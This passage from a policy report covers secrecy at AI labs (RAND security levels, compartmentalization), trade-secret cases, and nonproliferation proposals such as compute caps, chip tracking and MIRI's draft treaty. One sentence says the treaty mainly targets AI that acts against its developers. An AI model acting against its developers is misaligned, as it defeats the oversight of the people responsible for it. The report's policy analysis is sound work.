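| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
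| 5 | The top priorities of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate staff, buildings and suppliers |

The last column covers compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people hold a complete secret. The RAND team treats it as the main defence for ideas, because a company can't put everything its researchers know on one guarded server.

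They illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe writes a version without the sensitive parts, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write the answer, and a security officer reviews it before someone carries it out of the building.

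In this example, a question that takes a minute to answer without compartments might take days at level 5, and the answer would leave out things that Dr. Chen didn't know to ask about.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do, and a company could start on it now. Level 4 adds rules about travel, social media and remote work. Level 5 bans remote work on protected ideas and may include living quarters on site. It is also defined more weakly than the first four levels, which should "likely" stop their attackers, because it only requires that somebody could plausibly claim the system would stop most of its attackers.

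### The expert workshop

The levels rest largely on expert judgement. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten who contributed separately. They rated how feasible each of 44 ways of obtaining an insight would be for each kind of attacker, and how well each set of defences would work. RAND subtracted one rating from the other to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

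Participants worried most about people. An employee can accidentally give away a secret in casual conversation or a conference talk, and software can't prevent that. Several ways to obtain secrets seemed feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the company's mistakes, such as careless password handling or poor procedures when staff leave.

Participants broadly agreed on compartments, the importance of insiders and the two lowest levels. They split over expensive physical measures, such as rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Some people with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought they were essential against a state. Participants also disagreed about measures that would slow research. Both sides accepted that these measures improved security and had serious drawbacks, but they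 disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify them.

The workshop was poorly placed to settle that. RAND's list of the participants' expertise includes four security engineers, four security leaders and three human intelligence specialists, but only one person in AI research and one in AI safety. The workshop's judgements are therefore better evidence about how secrets escape than about what researchers would lose.

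### What it means that few people know

Concentration makes secrecy easier, because a secret is less likely to leak when fewer people hold it. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. A secret with 20 holders then has an 82 percent chance of staying secret for the year (0.99²⁰). With 100 holders, roughly the estimated number who hold the key know-how at a leading developer, the chance falls to 37 percent.

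Compartments limit how much leaks, though they don't reduce the chance that something does. If the company divides the 100 people into four groups of 25, each holding a different quarter of the know-how, the chance that at least one group leaks in a given year is still 63 percent. The chance that all four leak in the same year is only about 0.2 percent, or (1 − 0.99²⁵)⁴. Compartments help only if a quarter of the know-how is worth much less than the whole. That is true of a complicated training system but not of something like the transformer, which a company can't usefully split into four.

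It also assumes that nobody belongs to two groups, but the most valuable researchers often work on nearly every part of a project, as Noam Shazeer did on the transformer. Rivals also most want to hire these researchers. A small group therefore leaks less often, but each departure does more damage, and the company may have few people left who can do the same work. Recruiters can also use published author lists and credits to find people to approach.

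AI systems may weaken compartments too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can reveal restricted information to staff who aren't cleared for it. OpenAI's researchers now ask agents questions they used to ask colleagues, and such agents are useful largely because they have access to so much information. A company that gave each compartment its own agent would lose some of that benefit.

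The value of a secret depends on how long it lasts. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and a secret doubles what it gets from each dollar. Six months of exclusive use is then worth about $5 billion, and one month about $0.8 billion. If strict compartments slow the company's research by 20 percent, it loses 2.4 months of progress every year, so after two and a half years it has lost the six months that secrecy gained. The slowdown matters less if a rival mostly copies the company, because the rival slows down too. Still, a small permanent slowdown can cancel the benefit of protecting ideas that rivals would find within months.

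### The argument for strong secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the leading American labs treated security as an afterthought while developing the main ideas behind artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In his view, stealing those ideas could help a rival as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He thought the labs' failure to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and that companies would eventually need government help to protect them.

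Some leaders of AI laboratories have made similar points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code, and that spies were probably trying to steal them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research openly, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. Both companies profit from secrecy, which weakens their statements as evidence.

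The argument for secrecy is strongest if future ideas are more valuable than past ones and harder to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods increase effective compute about threefold a year, on top of roughly fivefold growth in the compute itself. A rival that got every new method for free would therefore match much of the leader's progress. Post-training methods are a particular worry, because a small group could apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download.

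The record since 2024 only partly supports the argument. Reasoning training spread within months even though OpenAI kept its method private, and the best open models have stayed within about a year of the leaders. Aschenbrenner could reply that poor security is one reason the gaps are short. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much theft, hiring, independent work and training on rivals' outputs each contributed. The short gaps therefore fit his view about as well as they fit the view that secrecy is futile.

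### What secrecy costs

The most direct harm from secrecy is slower research. Level 5 rules would have prevented the corridor conversation that brought Shazeer into the transformer project, because the groups involved would have worked in different buildings and been forbidden to discuss their work.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies are doing. DeepSeek's description of R1 improved because referees at *Nature* could ask questions about its data, which no referee could do for o1. The RAND levels include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upward. But from level 4 a company also reviews what staff publish and restricts what they post, and rules that stop an engineer from revealing a training method could also stop them from revealing a safety problem. Staff who see only one compartment may not know enough to recognise the problem.

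Aschenbrenner's own dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024, over an alleged leak, shows how hard this line is to draw. By his account, he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security for comment.

Nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. Britain allows them within reason, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some staff there not to join rivals for up to a year. Many ideas probably lose their value in less time than that, so such agreements could work quite well, but they also make a company less attractive to the people it most wants to hire.

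### Trade-secret cases

Trade-secret law protects particular information but leaves people free to use their general skills in a new job. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away staff and encouraging them to take confidential material, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

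xAI tried again with a revised complaint, and Lin dismissed that too in June, this time for good. She found that asking a new employee to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI's engineers knew that one former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, might have disclosed secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling leaves companies plenty of room to learn from the people they hire.

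xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025. It alleged that he sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and admitted in writing that he had taken secrets about its Grok model (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes the complaint). Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that complying with it could force Li to incriminate himself. The FBI was still investigating in February 2026. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, whom Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes, explained that anything Li said in the civil case could help prosecutors, while silence could count against him with the civil court.

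The most serious criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the total at over 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During that time a Chinese company offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

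Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

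Ding's files were mostly about infrastructure, which is detailed and bulky, so stealing it means copying documents and leaving a trail. Li's case also involves an alleged copy of a codebase. Someone who remembers a good training method leaves no trail, so court cases are a poor guide to how often ideas move between companies.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The penalty is light compared with what AI companies say their secrets are worth. In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, which Hess (2026) counted as five Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.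 Ding is appealing against his conviction.

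## Monitoring and nonproliferation, 2019 to 2026

Companies guard their methods to stay ahead of each other, but governments worry more that dangerous capabilities will reach terrorists, criminals or hostile states. Policy meant to prevent this is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons control. The appeal of this policy for AI depends on concentration, since five companies are much easier to monitor than five thousand.

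### From GPT-2 to a draft treaty

The first well-known attempt to slow the spread of a language model was voluntary. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate abusive posts. It released the rest in stages over nine months, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, probably because GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous.

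Staged release works only if the weights don't leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on what these controls were for. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say whether the controls have worked.

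Other rules target the size of a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed outright limits in a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

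The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. People could keep using existing models, but new training runs would face two thresholds.

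| Training compute | Rule | Past models in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | The 2017 transformer |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 |

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

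The draft also bans some research, including research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they do it because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The treaty allows sanctions against countries that break the rules or refuse to join and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

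In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a plan that needs no treaty at first. They argue that a state racing to dominate others with AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat deters everyone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

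Such threats don't deter terrorists, so the same three writers propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming each chip and its buyer, and officials would visit the buyer to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they had crossed a border without permission. The plan also calls for protecting model weights and research ideas, and building safeguards into the models.

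### Firms, people or compute

Leading firms are the easiest to monitor because there are few of them. Only twelve developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a MIRI study, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. One is to station auditors inside leading firms, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it contains a banned method, so that inspectors never see trade secrets. Neither measure would find a secret project.

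Watching people looks feasible if the right people are few. Scher and colleagues estimated the size of several groups.

| Group | Rough number |
|---|---|
| People whom David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, would trust to build a leading model with a huge budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
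| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The draft treaty would have officials interview people who used to do banned research, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. A partial precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that other countries couldn't hire them. Scher adds rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, sting operations and polygraphs, while noting that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The model for rewards is the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

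The small number of people behind past breakthroughs makes monitoring look easier than it is, because they were identified only after they had succeeded. DeepSeek's 18 core contributors to R1 included people who had recently been interns. A watch list drawn up in 2023 would probably have missed most of them.

Chips are physical, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

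An inspector also has to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users, so slow connections would block large training runs and still let existing models work. This needs only small changes to existing technology, whereas most other methods they reviewed need years of development.

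Monitoring experts becomes less useful as AI systems take over more research. A secret project has so far needed both experts and chips, but Scher points out that it will need only chips once AI can do the experts' work. The agents now doing routine research at OpenAI and Anthropic are a step in that direction.

### How much compute an innovation takes

Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, measured how much compute researchers had needed to develop new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second. An H100 runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

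| Innovation | Purpose | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splitting text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusting weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeping numbers in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splitting training across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
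| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The transformer figure covers every model in the 2017 paper and is less than twice the figure for the largest one alone. Under MIRI's assumptions, the 16 chips its treaty would leave unmonitored could do all that computation in about 42 minutes (7.3 days × 4 × 10¹⁹ / 10²²).

A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could show that the methods worked without training a whole model. Among the others, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

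Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow new methods much. He thought American export controls were also unlikely to do so, because rival countries already have enough chips for this kind of research. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need training runs will use about 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels would have more effect.

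These estimates could be too high or too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so the real cost was higher, but researchers under a cap would waste less. The catalogue leaves out post-training and anything closed developers kept secret.

Leaving out later tests matters most, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A strict cap would therefore allow many discoveries but make it harder to tell which ones were important. It would restrict the demonstration of breakthroughs much more than their origin.

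### Do few sources make control feasible?

People who think concentration makes AI controllable need four things to be true:

1. A few identifiable groups make the breakthroughs.
2. Without those groups, nobody else would make them soon.
3. A monitor can recognise the work before it succeeds.
4. After a breakthrough, a monitor can stop others from reproducing it.

The transformer, scaling laws, human feedback and reasoning training support some of these claims better than others.

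A few groups made the demonstrations, but their origins were spread more widely, among universities in Montreal, Texas and France as well as companies. Two of the most important groups were also very new. OpenAI was less than two years old when it helped develop methods for training neural networks with human feedback, and DeepSeek released R1 within two years of its founding.

The estimates that rivals would have found each breakthrough within six months to three years assume that those rivals were free to keep working. A worldwide ban would therefore make the delays longer, but a ban on only a few leading firms would not. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

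The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that regulators could recognise important work in advance. MIRI's draft treaty encourages research on specific applications, but several breakthroughs first appeared as that kind of research. The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a way to translate English into German and French, training with human feedback began with Tetris and simulated robots, and DeepSeek introduced its reinforcement learning algorithm in a paper about maths problems. A regulator could have caught all of these only by restricting much of machine learning. Scaling laws are the exception, because they predict how much a bigger model will improve, which is obviously useful to anyone who wants to build one.

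Whether a monitor could have stopped others from reproducing a breakthrough depends on the size of the training run. For years, universities lacked the compute to copy GPT-3. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips, 32 times the treaty's limit, and the same work would take 16 chips nearly nine months even if they had enough memory for the model. But Google trained the transformer on eight much weaker chips. OpenAI's reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the treaty's lower threshold, though it started from GPT-3. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the compute barrier, as DeepSeek-V3's weights did for reasoning training.

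Monitoring would have worked reasonably well on GPT-3 and poorly on the transformer. It can delay large demonstrations and expensive copies, but most of the ideas behind them would still have spread.

### Stopping a discovery and slowing its spread

Stopping a first discovery requires monitoring research in every country, before anyone knows which research is important, for as long as the danger lasts. Slowing the spread of a known capability is easier because monitors know what to look for, but the capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

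Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Training the best model at any moment takes an enormous cluster, so governments can find the few developers able to do it. Terrorists don't need the best model. If a certain level of capability is enough to help a novice attack a power grid, the risk depends on how many people can reach that level, and that number grows as costs fall. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

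*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples of falling training costs. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the start-up Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

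Cheaper training has two effects in their model. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get better performance from their existing budget. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually reach dangerous capabilities first. Governments can learn about these capabilities by watching large developers, but the rest of the world will reach them later.

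Whether followers ever fully catch up depends on what one measures, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a developer whose spending grows every year with one on a fixed budget. Better chips and shared methods multiply the second developer's effective compute by a each year, and higher spending raises the first developer's rate to b. If P is performance and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is:

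P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

They prove that this gap shrinks to zero for any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. They call a measure "meek" if the gap disappears in this way, after the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth. Given mild conditions on the curve, a measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C); otherwise, some gap always remains.

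The same two models can give both results. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model must get every step right. If its error rate per step is ε, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of length:

n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε)

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, now | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Longest task at 50% success, now | 69 steps | 17 steps | 52 steps |
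| Errors per step, later | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| Longest task at 50% success, later | 693 steps | 86 steps | 607 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up in accuracy and fallen much further behind in the length of task it can manage.

Some dangers arise once AI reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known weapon. Fogelson and colleagues say limits on compute only delay the spread of such capabilities. Other dangers are contests, such as finding a flaw in software before its defenders do, where a lasting advantage in chips could matter a lot. Export controls make more sense for contests between states than for keeping a fixed skill away from criminals. However, the results describe the long run, and a gap that eventually closes can widen for years first.

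### What a delay buys

Toner objects to trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. She supports short delays because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when people learn that a capability is coming and when it reaches those who would misuse it. Defenders can use that time to strengthen likely targets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model that cost $500 million to train can help a novice break into hospital computers. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives the yearly fall in the cost of training a model with that capability.

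| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Time until training costs $5 million | Time until training costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 60-fold | 85-fold | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

Criminals don't have to wait that long if someone releases an equally good model for download. Open-weight models trail the leaders by several months. If the lag is six months and hospitals need nine months to fix their systems, they are exposed for three months. Testing the leading model before its release, so that the danger is discovered one month earlier, and delaying open releases by two months would remove that exposure. If the repairs take three years, the same measures would cut the exposure only from 30 months to 27.

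A delay of months is therefore useful for problems that defenders can fix in about that time. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, though small hospitals and power companies may take years to install the patch. For biology, Toner suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. Some of these would take years, but a government can start before any dangerous model exists, and they would also help in an ordinary pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation in general as a necessary complement to restrictions on models.

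The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that automatic tools available for anyone to download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained at least as much as attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology, by contrast, may strongly favour attackers even if defenders have better models.

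Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. MIRI's treaty mainly addresses AI that acts against its developers, a danger society has little experience of adapting to, so the treaty's supporters can accept most of her argument without changing their position.

### The nuclear comparison

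In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen worked it out. Lawyers call this rule "born secret". The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

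The use of the atomic bomb in 1945 revealed that it worked, which was one of the most valuable facts about it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 similarly revealed that reasoning training worked.

Eighty years after the first atomic bombs, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. This is probably less because the design is secret than because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and governments can monitor the plants that make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors such plants with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. For AI, this record supports controlling chips rather than ideas, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it to make that argument.

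The comparison fails in several ways, one of which is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year. Toner imagines that if it did, inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

AI models also differ from nuclear weapons because their weights can be copied for almost nothing, while each new bomb needs its own uranium. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted, so a treaty signed after someone has trained a dangerous model would require monitoring much smaller groups of chips.

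The knowledge behind the atomic bomb came from a secret government project, while most of modern AI came from published papers and from companies that hire from each other. Strict control of AI would also burden civilians far more, because hospitals, schools and offices use the chips and models that would be controlled, while nuclear material has few civilian uses.

### The cost to science and civil liberties

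MIRI's draft treaty would forbid people to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. An international body would define what is prohibited and could later change the definition. Scher also lists proposals for some researchers to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Such rules would heavily affect universities, which have produced many of the ideas that needed little compute, including FlashAttention and direct preference optimization. They would also make it harder for outsiders to check safety claims.

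Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly harmful organisms. They could name those experiments because they already knew which organisms and toxins were dangerous. In 2017, nobody could have written a similar list for AI that covered the transformer without also covering most machine translation research.

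Controls on encryption are a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996, American export rules treated encryption software as a kind of weapon, and the government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history as a warning, while Scher and colleagues cite the same export rules as a precedent for containing AI research.

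Monitoring researchers would affect people who had broken no law. Former AI developers could face interviews involving foreign governments, checks on their employment and surveillance software on their work computers. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression. He also speculates that a credible legal ban alone would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If he is roughly right, interviewing thousands of ordinary academics would add little. The remaining risk would come mainly from secret state projects, which whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are better placed to find.

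Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current course is the greater threat to freedom, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unmatched power. How persuasive this is depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years might reasonably accept much more intrusion than someone who doubts it is coming soon, who would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to avoid an unlikely one.

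Some measures are far less restrictive. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as modest, and see value in voluntary tests before release if they give defenders more time. They worry that a failing nonproliferation policy leads to stricter ones, and that each new technology would bring another round of restrictions. Barnett recommends steps that don't restrict research yet, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and keeping chip production in a few places. He would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. University laboratories could still run most of their experiments, but a few cloud companies would decide whether they got computing power and at what price.
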